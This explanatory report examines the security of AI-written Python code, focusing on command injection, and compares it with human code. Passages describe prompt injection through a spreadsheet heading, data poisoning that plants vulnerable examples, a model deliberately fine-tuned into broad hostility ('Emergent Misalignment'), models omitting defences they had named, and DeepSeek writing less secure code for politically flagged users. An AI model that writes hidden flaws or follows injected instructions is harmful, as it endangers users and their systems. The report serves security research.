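Cases rose sharply in early 2026. In April, Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gave a slightly earlier total of 74, about 18 from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* breaks those 56 down into 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March.

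This increase doesn't mean that AI-written code became less secure, because signed AI commits were also multiplying. Almost half of those in Liu and colleagues' data were less than three months old. A single project can also have a large effect on such small totals. Five of the ten recent cases on the Radar's front page are in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

The Radar can't rank the tools by security either. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of its cases, but Georgia Tech's Hanqing Zhao said this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

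Georgia Tech lists command injection among the vulnerability types it has confirmed, but doesn't say how many cases there are or in which languages. None of the ten recent cases involves command injection, and none is in Python. They involve problems such as missing permission checks and path traversal. Seven are in TypeScript, with one each in JavaScript, Go and C or C++. The published summaries therefore don't identify any CVE for command injection that an AI tool introduced in Python code. This absence is weak evidence that the flaw is rare, because there are only 78 cases in all languages and so much code is unsigned.

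### Programs that run a model's output

Some advisories involve both a language model and `eval` or `exec`, but describe a different problem. PlotAI is a Python library that draws charts from requests in ordinary language. It asks a language model to write the plotting code and then runs the answer. Stripped to its essentials, a program of this kind looks like this:

```python
code = ask_model("Plot monthly sales as a bar chart")
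exec(code)
```

A March 2025 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing reports that PlotAI did not validate its language model's output, so an attacker could run any Python code. The developers responded by commenting out the vulnerable line.

With PlotAI, the model's answer is the untrusted input. The vulnerability is in the program that runs the answer, and a person may have written every line of that program. In the `ls` example, the model wrote an unsafe call before the attack, and a developer put it into an application. The attacker then sends a directory name to that application and never interacts with the model. An attack on PlotAI does involve the model, which generates the untrusted input during the attack.

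Even a model that had always written safe code would not solve PlotAI's problem, because an attacker could influence what it writes, a technique called prompt injection. For example, if the program shows the model a spreadsheet from someone else, text in a column heading could act as an instruction. The model might then write harmful code by following that instruction, not because it had learned a bad habit from public repositories. A model can also write destructive code by mistake, without an attacker.

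The severity depends on who controls the input, as with any call to `exec`. If a charting tool is part of a public website, an outsider may be able to run code on the server.

The two problems also need different repairs. An unsafe `ls` call has a safe equivalent, but `exec(code)` has none when its purpose is to run whatever the model writes. `ast.literal_eval` would reject a plotting script. The tool can instead ask the model for a JSON description of the chart, with the chart type and the columns to use. Ordinary code can check those values and draw the chart, so the model's answer never runs as a program. If the tool needs generated code, it can run that code in a separate container with no access to passwords or private files. Restrictions inside the same Python process are not enough, and Fedora's guide warns about sandboxes of that kind.

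Scanners don't make this distinction. Semgrep's rule for `exec` would match the call above because its argument is a variable, whether the value came from a model or a web form. CodeQL would report a path only if it treated the model's reply as outside input. Searching repositories for `eval` and `exec` can therefore find programs that run model output, but it does not show how often models write unsafe calls themselves.

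The Radar would include a case like PlotAI's only if an AI tool had written the commit that added the `exec` line. This can happen if a developer asks a coding agent to build a charting tool and the agent writes code that runs another model's output with `exec`. The agent has then written a code injection flaw, with the other model's output as the untrusted input.

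## Comparisons with code written by people

Comparing the security of code written by language models and by people requires flaw rates for both on the same tasks. Pearce and colleagues found flaws in 38% of Copilot's Python programs, but they gave the prompts only to Copilot, so their result doesn't show whether programmers would have done better or worse.

Comparing a model's flaw rate with a human rate from another study isn't enough to show which writes safer code, because flaw rates depend on more than who wrote the code. The tasks and languages have to match, since both affect which flaws are possible, and the same scanner or reviewer has to check both sets of code. Longer programs have more places for a mistake, and projects differ in how carefully their developers work. Code in a popular project has often been reviewed, while a benchmark usually scores a model's first answer.

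Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, call for giving people and models the same instructions and environment, matching models to people of comparable skill, and assessing security only in code that works. Few published comparisons come close to meeting these conditions, and their findings contradict each other. One, by Licorish and colleagues, used the same 72 tasks for the human and model code, but a single person wrote all the human solutions.

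### Finished code from the same projects

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-written code with human code from the same GitHub projects. Like Schreiber and Tippe, they found the AI-written code by searching for comments that credit an AI tool. They used rules to remove files that mentioned a tool for another reason, such as programs that call ChatGPT. A language model judged most of the files that the rules couldn't classify, and the researchers labelled the rest by hand. When they checked samples of the accepted files, 88 of 100 chosen by the rules and 85 of 100 chosen by the model contained AI-written code.

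Mao and colleagues then worked out how much of each file the comment covered. A comment just above a function normally covers that function, and one at the top of a file covers the whole file. In another manual check, this step was right for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

For each piece of AI-written code, the researchers looked for up to two pieces of human code in the same project and language, preferably in a nearby folder and within 20% of its length. The human code predated the project's first known AI-assisted commit, so an AI tool is unlikely to have written it. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other parts of files, and for 7,471 whole files.

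| CodeQL alerts per thousand lines, all languages | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk alerts | 0.514 | 0.520 |

In Python, the human code had a higher density of both total alerts and high-risk alerts. In C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, it had a lower density of high-risk alerts, so the overall figures were almost equal.

The gap in all alerts is a poor measure of security. Two kinds of unused code, variables that a program never reads and code that never runs, made up 51.0% of the alerts in human code and 44.6% in AI-written code. Without them, the alert densities would be about 6.6 for human code and 5.6 for AI-written code, so unused code accounts for roughly 70% of the gap. The high-risk alerts are more relevant, and human and AI-written code are level on those. Mao and colleagues do not discuss command injection.

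The matching also leaves some differences between the human and AI-written code. The human code is older, and a function of similar length in a nearby folder usually does a different job. Developers chose to keep the AI-written code, probably edited it, and labelled it as AI-written. Those who label such code may check it more carefully than those who don't.

### The same function written twice

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human and model versions of the same Python functions. The human versions were 285,249 functions from popular GitHub projects, each with a docstring briefly describing what it does. ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote a new version of every function from its description, and the latter two also had the function's first line. The ChatGPT versions came from an existing dataset made with GPT-3.5 Turbo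 in April 2023.

A follow-up, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), adds C and brings the total to 787,562 functions. Its main Python results reuse the earlier paper's functions and counts, so they do not independently confirm its findings. Both papers used Semgrep to look for security flaws.

| Author of the Python code | Functions with a security finding | Average lines | Command injection findings (CWE-78) | Code injection findings (CWE-95) |
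|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.55% | 12.8 | 2,243 | 1,065 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 8.02% | 6.8 | 13,419 | 1,462 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.02% | 5.7 | 10,908 | At most 1,305 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.72% | 7.2 | 7,318 | 1,076 |

The models had between three and six times as many command injection findings as people. Code injection differed much less, with 37% more findings for ChatGPT and almost no difference for Qwen. (DeepSeek's figure is an upper limit, because code injection fell outside its ten most frequent flaws.)

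Command injection also explains most of the overall difference. ChatGPT's code had 14,357 more findings than the human code, and 11,176 of those were for command injection. For the other two models, command injection made up about 60% of the difference. The gap is wider per line of code, because the models' functions were about half as long. The human code had roughly 0.6 command injection findings per thousand lines, and the models' code had between 3.5 and 7.

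These are the largest published counts of command injection in matched human and AI-written Python, but the match has a weakness. Egli and Balebako object that a model given only a description starts with a different task from the programmer, who had the whole project to work with. This could matter a great deal for command injection. Suppose a project has a helper function, `run_tool`, that starts other programs:

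```python
# The developer's version
def list_directory(dirname):
    return run_tool("ls", dirname)

# A model's version, written from the description
def list_directory(dirname):
    return subprocess.check_output(f"ls {dirname}", shell=True)
```

Semgrep would flag only the second version. If `run_tool` also uses a shell, the project has the same flaw, but Semgrep would report it once, in the helper, even if fifty functions call it. Without information about the helper, the model has to write the call itself.

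Some indirect support for this explanation comes from Pylint, a Python code quality checker that Cotroneo and colleagues also ran. It counted every place where code outside a class used a part that the class marks as internal, which is a rough sign that a function relies on the rest of its project. The human functions had 202,259 such cases, Qwen's had 105,770 and ChatGPT's had 7,108, the reverse of their order for command injection. Three sources of code are too few to prove a link, and neither paper tests how much of the gap the missing context explains.

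Semgrep also flags insecure patterns without establishing that they are exploitable. Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms affect every author equally and so cancel out in the comparison. They accept that this fails when a rule suits one author's style better than another's. The helper function above would be such a case. They did not test whether the generated functions worked.

The models are old, and newer ones may do better. When Improta and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, a later open-weight model from OpenAI, rewrite 1,000 of the Python functions, fewer of them had security findings than ChatGPT's versions. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 200 Python tasks from their new benchmark, CQBench:

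| Python, 200 tasks | People | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a security finding | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Functions with a high-severity finding | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Command injection findings | 8 | 26 |

Claude's functions were almost exactly as long as the human ones, so length can't explain this gap, but the choice of tasks might. CQBench includes a task only if at least two of the three older models each had several findings on it, with at least one type in common, and it has no similar requirement for the human version. If Claude tends to make the same mistakes as older models, this selection raises its rate more than the human rate. The test shows that a 2026 model still produces these patterns, but the gap on ordinary tasks is probably smaller.

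The models did worse in Java than in Python, with findings in 6% to 20% of their functions, compared with 3% of human-written ones. In C, human-written code had more high-severity findings than any model's code, mainly because of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its memory. But DeepSeek-Coder and gpt-oss-20B had about twice as many command injection findings as people did (1,450 and 1,088, compared with 598), while Qwen had about as many as people did.

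### Why the comparisons disagree

For Python, Mao and colleagues found more alerts in human code, while Cotroneo and colleagues found more in the models' code. Different units don't explain the disagreement, because counting Cotroneo and colleagues' findings per thousand lines puts the models' code even further above human code.

Cotroneo and colleagues scanned code as the model wrote it, while Mao and colleagues scanned code that developers had already chosen and added to a project. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers revise AI suggestions to fit the surrounding code. A developer could remove an unsafe shell call during that revision, but Mao and colleagues had no earlier drafts to check whether this happens.

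The CodeQL alerts include many code quality problems, while Cotroneo and colleagues used only Semgrep's security rules. Semgrep can also flag unsafe shell calls in standalone helper functions, which CodeQL often misses. A model that often writes such functions would look much worse in a Semgrep count than in a CodeQL count.

Mao and colleagues compare code from the same project that does different jobs, while Cotroneo and colleagues compare code that does the same job but is written outside the project. Both results could be correct. Models may write more unsafe calls than people do when given only a short description, and the finished code in repositories may still be no worse than people's.

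### Programmers with and without an assistant

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving people the same tasks and deciding at random who gets an AI assistant. The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). It analysed the work of 47 people, most of them students, of whom 33 had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex and 14 did not. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours.

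Three of the tasks were in Python:

| Python task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file only if it is in a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |

None of the tasks involved command injection. The other three tasks were a database query and a web page in JavaScript, and a number-formatting function in C. Perry and colleagues dropped the web page from their analysis because the instructions were too vague. The database query is the closest to command injection. On that task, 36% of answers written with the assistant allowed SQL injection, compared with 7% of those written without it.

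The groups were small. Only three people without the assistant (21%) and one with it (3%) signed a message securely. Simple tests found significant differences on several tasks. But when Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, people with the assistant had about half the odds of writing a secure answer, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). No single task showed a significant effect of the assistant after a correction for testing several tasks.

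On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did, although their answers were more often insecure. Within the assistant group, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones, with average trust ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 on the file task.

A larger experiment with a later assistant found no such harm. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 developers to build part of a web application in Python with Flask. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. Two researchers scored each program from 0 to 5, giving one point for each of five flaws it avoided, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

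The scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Jost and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. They also told all participants to pay attention to security, which may have reduced any difference between the groups. They left out command injection because its details depend on the operating system.

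*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a study in which 44 professional developers worked both with and without GitHub Copilot, so the comparison isn't affected by differences between separate groups of people. The tasks used security APIs, which are library functions meant for security work. Copilot helped the developers write working code, especially on harder tasks. Nobody wrote a fully secure solution with or without it, so that measure can't show which condition was worse for security. Only a few developers considered security when they used Copilot, although they knew that the researchers would assess it.

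### Whether models are worse than people

The case that models write less secure code than people depends mainly on the paired functions. There, all three older models had more command injection findings than people, and Claude Opus 4.8 had more on the selected tasks. Misplaced trust could add to the problem, because people who believe an answer is secure have less reason to check it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an insecure hash function. Warnings did not stop participants from relying too much on the chatbot.

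Some evidence suggests that models are no worse than people, who often make these mistakes unaided. Fewer than half of Perry and colleagues' participants without an assistant solved any of the Python tasks securely. In a sample more than three times as large, Jost and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without an assistant. They also describe two earlier experiments in C. In one, with 58 students, those with an assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. In the other, with 25 people, Copilot users wrote more secure code on the harder task. Mao and colleagues' data on high-risk alerts also support this view for finished code.

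The first case is stronger for command injection in Python, because only the paired functions provide data on that flaw. But those data are scanner matches in unedited code, mostly from models several generations old. They are reasonable evidence that models that can't see the project write insecure patterns more often than people do, but much weaker evidence that software built with AI has more exploitable vulnerabilities.

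### The argument from volume

AI could increase the number of flaws even if models and people made mistakes at the same rate. If developers write more code with AI, the same rate produces more flaws. The number left after review depends on the amount of code $L$, the number of flaws per line $d$, and the share of flaws that review catches $r$:

$$\text{remaining flaws} = L \times d \times (1 - r)$$

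Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a year with 0.52 high-risk alerts per thousand lines, the rate Mao and colleagues found in human code, and each alert is a real flaw. The code then has 52 flaws. If reviewers have time to read 80,000 lines and catch half the flaws in them, about 31 remain. If AI doubles the team's output, at the almost identical rate for AI code, there are 103 flaws. Reviewers who still read only 80,000 lines catch about 21 of them, which leaves 82, or 2.6 times as many as before.

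To keep the number at 31, review would have to catch about 70% of flaws instead of 40%. Improta and colleagues worry that review could fall short in this way, because developers increasingly commit AI-written code with little inspection.

The argument works only if AI increases the amount of code, which isn't certain for every developer. Egli and Balebako cite a trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with AI tools. The older models also used about half as many lines as people for the same function, so at the same rate of flaws per line they would have produced fewer flaws per function.

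The extra code also has to be somewhere an attacker can reach. If someone who couldn't program before uses AI to write a script that tidies their own photo folder, that adds to the amount of code in the world and perhaps to the number of unsafe shell calls. But nobody else can supply the script's input unless the photos and their file names come from other people.

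## Why models repeat unsafe calls

Language models learn to program largely from people's code, which also contains unsafe calls. OpenAI's paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), suggested that the model picks up "bad habits" from insecure code in its training data, and Pearce and colleagues made a similar guess about Copilot. Other causes may also contribute. The unsafe form can be shorter and still work on ordinary input, prompts rarely mention security, functional tests rarely check for it, and the model often cannot tell where a function's input comes from.

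### Unsafe calls in public code

*A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell, 2021) describes a Bandit scan of 197,726 packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python libraries. Bandit reported 749,864 issues, and 46% of the packages had at least one. Injection warnings and generic warnings, such as those for ignored errors, made up 52% of the total, and warnings about `subprocess` were prominent among them.

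Most of these warnings had low severity. Bandit also flags `subprocess` calls that use no shell, so the count shows that public Python code often runs other programs, but not how often it does so unsafely. Bandit's checks for `eval` and `exec` are no more selective. If 0.01% of the issues were real vulnerabilities, there would be 75 of them, not the more than 7,000 that Ruohonen and colleagues give. Reaching 7,000 would take about 1%.

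Stack Overflow answers are another likely source of training data. Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019), in *Snakes in Paradise*, searched 529,054 code snippets from 44,966 Python-related answers and found at least one insecure practice in 7.1% of the answers. The most common was code injection, found in 2,319 snippets. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeated the search on data released four years later and found 5,734 snippets with code injection. The total number of snippets had fallen to 239,575, so the share with code injection rose from 0.4% to 2.4%. Over the same period, the share of questions with an insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%. The 5,734 snippets must therefore come from about 590 questions, or nearly ten per question.

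Both searches looked for the names of functions that programmers often misuse, so they can't distinguish `eval` on a constant from `eval` on a web parameter. The single figure for code injection also doesn't show how much of it is `eval`, `exec` or `subprocess`.

In *Share, But Be Aware*, Rahman, Rahman and Williams (2019) counted `exec` separately. They found 11 uses of it in 5,822 Python Gists (short pieces of code shared on GitHub), and 2,372 cases of "command injection". The second number is probably much too high, because their rule for command injection also counts programs that merely read command-line arguments.

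The share of unsafe calls among calls that do the same job predicts what a model will write better than their share of all code does. If a prompt asks for a program that runs `ping`, a model that imitates its training data will write the unsafe form about as often as programmers do when they run commands.

Wang, Chen and Wang (2025) give a rough idea of that rate in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python*. They searched six popular projects, including Django and PyTorch, for functions that use `eval`, `exec`, `subprocess` or similar calls from the `os` module, and found 190. Tests and manual review showed that 82 were vulnerable and 106 were not, while two couldn't be tested. The vulnerable functions made up 44% of those with a result, close to Copilot's 45% on the ping task in 2023, though the mix of calls is different.

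The tests passed hostile text directly to each function, so "vulnerable" here means unsafe if an outsider chooses the arguments. One tested function, from PyTorch, lists the child processes of a running program. It uses an f-string to put a process number into a `pgrep` command, which it runs through a shell. If PyTorch supplies the number, an attacker can't exploit this code. But a model trained on it still gets an example, from a respected project, of building a shell command with an f-string.

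### From training data to output

Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques*, ran Bandit on three datasets used to train code models. These were the most frequent warnings related to command or code injection:

| Dataset | Python samples | Warning | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 117,232 | Use of `eval` | 1,229 |
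| Code Clippy | 139,655 | `subprocess` call without a shell | 1,594 |
| CodeXGlue | 251,820 | `subprocess` call without a shell | 1,389 |

APPS contains solutions to programming contests and interview problems. In these solutions, `eval` probably often reads the contest's test data, which no attacker controls. The same call is dangerous in a web application, where an attacker may control the input.

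The `subprocess` warnings are for calls that don't use a shell. Warnings about calls with `shell=True` were not among the top three for any dataset. The third most common warning in CodeXGlue had 1,233 cases, so at most 47% of the `subprocess` calls in that dataset used a shell. A model that copied these proportions would usually call `subprocess` without a shell when it chose `subprocess` over `os.system`.

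Some of the calls without a shell are still poor examples. Siddiq and colleagues print this one, slightly modified:

```python
subprocess.Popen("python -m http.server --cgi 8000 --name " + project_name)
```

This fails on Linux because the whole command is one string. Adding `shell=True` would make it run, but would also allow command injection if an outsider chose the project name.

Siddiq and colleagues examined 16,400 programs that ten versions of GPT-Neo, a small open model, wrote for 164 short programming problems. The security scanner Bandit produced 184 warnings of six types, including warnings about `eval` but not `subprocess`. The same types of warning appeared in the training data, so the researchers concluded that models pick up bad patterns from that data and repeat them in their output.

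This is only a correlation. Some of the warning types, such as `assert`, are common in almost any collection of Python code, and the version of GPT-Neo that had no extra training on these datasets triggered warnings too. In APPS, `eval` caused almost half of the warnings, but the version trained further on APPS alone triggered only two warnings in 1,640 programs. Bandit couldn't parse 82% of those programs, so that low number is hard to interpret.

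*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review, lists ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output. One found that a training collection contained 19,944 files with known vulnerabilities that newer versions of those files fix. Another found that Copilot reproduced vulnerable code more often than the corrected version.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) studied a path traversal flaw that appears many times in public code. Popular chatbots wrote it in 76 of 80 attempts, and the study concludes that they had learned the pattern. They probably had, but the same result could occur if the flawed version were the most obvious way for both programmers and models to do the job.

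Imitation alone also can't explain why the models in Cotroneo and colleagues' comparison had three to six times as many command injection findings as people. Part of the gap could come from the way a system chooses among possible tokens. Many systems adjust the probabilities $p_i$ with a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged, and lower temperatures favour whatever was already most likely. Suppose the model chooses between the unsafe and safe forms in a single step, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At $T = 0.2$ the probability of the unsafe form rises to 88%. A small majority in the training data can therefore become a large one in the output. Lowering the temperature would help if the safe form were more common.

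### Training without the flawed code

The direct way to test the effect of training data is to train the same model twice, with and without the flawed examples. Xia and Alalfi (2025) did this in *Taught by the Flawed*, using 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from GitHub. They ran Bandit on each function and removed the 6,965 (about 6%) that triggered any warning. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two copies of CodeT5, an existing code model, one on all the functions and the other on the remaining 106,846.

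Each copy answered five prompts. Xia and Alalfi scored the programs by hand for correctness and security, and checked them with Bandit. They marked security as not applicable if a program was too incoherent or incomplete to judge.

| Prompt | Trained on all functions | Trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Incorrect, security not applicable | Incorrect, security not applicable |
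| Look up a user in an SQL database | Correctable, not secure | Correctable, secure |
| Run a shell command | Incorrect, security not applicable | Incorrect, security not applicable |
| Evaluate an expression | Incorrect, security not applicable | Incorrect, security not applicable |
| Load data from a file | Correct, secure | Correct, secure |

On the shell prompt, neither program ran a command. The copy trained on all the functions repeated a two-line check of the command's last character 54 times. On the expression prompt, neither program used `eval` or evaluated the expression any other way. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about command injection or code injection.

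Only the database prompt supports the claim that filtering made the output more secure. The copy trained on all the functions inserted the username into the query as text, while the copy trained on the filtered set used placeholders. But the program with placeholders repeated the same conditions many times and never supplied a username, so it would not have run. The scoring was also generous for the file-loading prompt, where one of the two programs marked correct read the data into one variable and returned a different one.

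Xia and Alalfi submitted each prompt three times but got identical answers, probably because of a low temperature, so the comparison covers only five programs per copy. They call the evidence weak. A larger test of the same kind might still provide little evidence about shell commands, because a Bandit filter removes safe `subprocess` calls along with unsafe ones, leaving the model almost no examples of how to run a command properly.

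Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did find an effect in a much larger experiment, *Quality In, Quality Out*. They collected 4.4 million Python functions and scanned them with 686 Semgrep rules for security and other aspects of quality. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions. About a fifth of those, or 1% of the whole set, had a security finding. Command injection and `eval` injection were among the five most frequent security flaws.

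The team fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on all the functions. They fine-tuned another on only the functions that were not flagged and had no syntax errors. They then had both copies and the original model write the same 551,641 functions.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with any finding | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
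| All findings | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security findings | About 5,150 | About 5,030 | About 2,760 |
| Problems solved on HumanEval, a coding test | 39% | 51% | 50% |

The security row is calculated from the percentages Improta and colleagues give for each category. Cleaning the training data cut the total number of findings by 69% but security findings by only 45%, with almost no loss in the ability to write working code. Because the two fine-tuned copies differed only in their data, this is evidence that the cleaning caused the reductions.

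The experiment with fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-Coder doesn't show that training data explains every flaw. The team used Semgrep both to clean the fine-tuning data and to check the output, so the copy trained on cleaned data may have learned to avoid what Semgrep detects while still making mistakes that it misses. The remaining security findings could come from DeepSeek-Coder's original training on two trillion tokens, which the team could not clean. The copy trained on all the functions also left the parentheses off function calls and wrote `if` statements whose branches did the same thing, although both mistakes were rare in its fine-tuning data. Models can evidently produce bad code without copying it from their fine-tuning examples.

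The security totals cover every type of flaw, so the drop for command injection alone could be larger or smaller than 45%.

### Code that passes ordinary tests

The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes working but insecure code as the "path of least resistance" for a model trained on public repositories. This explanation makes sense for a calculator, where `eval` is the shortest solution, but is less convincing for the directory example, where `["ls", dirname]` is shorter than the f-string with `shell=True`.

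A shell saves more work when one program feeds its output to another. These two versions do the same job:

```python
output = check_output("dmesg | grep hda", shell=True)

p1 = Popen(["dmesg"], stdout=PIPE)
p2 = Popen(["grep", "hda"], stdin=p1.stdout, stdout=PIPE)
output = p2.communicate()[0]
```

The shell version is also the command a person would type at a prompt, and manuals and tutorials print commands in that form. A model could write it by copying a familiar line and replacing `hda` with a variable. This is a plausible explanation for the habit, but no experiment described here isolates the effect of length or familiarity.

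Functional tests do nothing to discourage the habit, because both versions pass. They could even strengthen it. Suppose a developer has a model write many programs, keeps those that pass functional tests, and trains the model on them. If $u$ is the share of drafts that use the unsafe form, and $q_u$ and $q_s$ are the chances that unsafe and safe drafts pass, the unsafe share among the programs kept is

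$$u' = \frac{u\,q_u}{u\,q_u + (1-u)\,q_s}$$

When a model is trained on those of its own drafts that pass tests, the share of unsafe calls stays the same if both forms pass equally often and grows if the unsafe form passes more often. The safe form offers more ways to go wrong, such as forgetting to split a command into a list. With hypothetical pass rates of 95% for unsafe drafts and 80% for safe ones, a model that starts at 50% unsafe would reach 54% after one round and 70% after five, assuming each round fully shifts the model to the new share and the pass rates stay the same. Adding a security test that rejects the unsafe programs would reverse the trend.

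The lack of security instructions in prompts seems to explain only part of the problem, because models often write vulnerable code even when asked for secure code. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, asking for secure code at the outset reduced the path traversal flaw from 76 to 56 of 80 attempts, which still left 70% of the programs vulnerable. An explicit security prompt improved results by an average of only four percentage points across the models that Blain and Noiseux tested. On their C memory allocation tasks, even an instruction to guard against overflow had no measurable effect.

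Models seem able to recognise many of the flaws they write, so ignorance doesn't adequately explain the unsafe calls either. When Blain and Noiseux had five models review 89 of their own flawed programs, the models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. That rate may overstate their skill, since a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Mistral Large did score 100%, on 17 programs. Still, the result fits with Kabanov's finding that models sometimes named the right defence in their plans and then left it out of the code. The 2021 Codex paper had already suggested treating insecure code as an alignment problem, meaning that a model may be able to write better code than it does. It found no clear tendency for larger models to write more or less secure code.

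### Where the input comes from

If a programmer asks a model only for a helper function such as `list_dir(dirname)`, the request doesn't show whether the name will be a constant or come from an untrusted user on the internet. In much of the code the model learned from, an unsafe-looking call may have been harmless because the program supplied its own input, such as a process number in PyTorch. The model could have learned the pattern from such code and then used it where it is unsafe.

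This can't be the whole explanation, because models also write unsafe calls when the source of the input is visible. In the directory example from Huang and colleagues, the line that reads `dirname` from the web request comes just before the model's code, yet they report that their base model still frequently built the command with an f-string. Copilot's ping task also took its input from a web request.

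*SOSecure* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4, which a user had asked for a Flask web application that executes shell commands:

```python
command = request.args.get('command', '')
subprocess.call(command, shell=True)
```

The untrusted input is one line above the call, so missing context doesn't explain the unsafe call. However, the request was for a program that runs commands, and an argument list would still let a visitor choose which program to run. A safer answer would have restricted the choice to a few permitted commands or asked who would use the application. The example is better evidence that GPT-4 followed a dangerous request than that it wrote the call in the wrong form.

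A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing a model's output for the same function with and without the code that calls it. If models wrote safe calls when the prompt showed a web parameter, lack of context would be the main cause. The directory and ping examples suggest that many unsafe calls would remain.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Public code contains both safe and unsafe examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure examples alone, using 6,000 Python completions in which an assistant answered a coding request with vulnerable code and didn't mention the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests that were not in the training set.

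The training also changed the model's behaviour outside programming. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. This wider effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was still insecure, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

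The 80% figure shows how strongly training examples can influence a model, but it is weak evidence about ordinary models, whose training data is not uniformly insecure. Betley and colleagues also tested the model on the kind of request it had been trained to answer with insecure code.

An attacker could try to make a model write unsafe code by planting vulnerable examples in its training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Improta and colleagues describe a small experiment on Python code generators, with fewer than 700 training functions, in which increasing the number of vulnerable examples led to more vulnerabilities in the output.

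### Other text in the prompt

*SoK* (2025) tested whether insecure code in a prompt makes models more likely to reproduce flaws, using 200 functions from BigVul, a collection of vulnerabilities in C and C++. Six models received either the vulnerable or the repaired version of each function. The vulnerable version raised the rate at which models reproduced flaws by 1.0% to 5.5%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the Python task on unsafe deserialisation, by contrast, the prompt had already imported an unsafe loader, and most models used it. An unsafe function that is ready to call may have more influence than a flawed example elsewhere in the prompt.

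Words unrelated to programming may also affect how secure the code is. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks. It added phrases to the model's general instructions about who the code was for, such as a company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. With 121 combinations and five attempts at each task, this gave 30,250 answers. Another language model scored their security. It correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored.

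With no added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet figure of 27.2% is uncertain because it comes from only 250 of the 30,250 answers. Of those 250 programs, 68 were vulnerable, and Wilson's formula gives a range of about 22% to 33%. The true range is wider, because the 250 answers cover only 50 different tasks. Picking out one of the largest increases among 121 combinations also tends to exaggerate the effect. The prompt added both an industrial control system and Tibet, and a comparison with the same system in no named place would show how much of the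 increase was due to Tibet. The results for several related political topics are more persuasive than this single figure.

CrowdStrike says it doesn't know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It points to Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training to meet those rules may have taught the model to associate certain names with something negative, and that association could have affected its code, much as training on insecure code affected answers on other subjects in Betley and colleagues' experiment. These phrases may instead resemble parts of the training data where the code is worse. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations, and they combine ten security categories, so they don't show whether the model wrote more unsafe shell calls.

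## Attempts to make models write safer code

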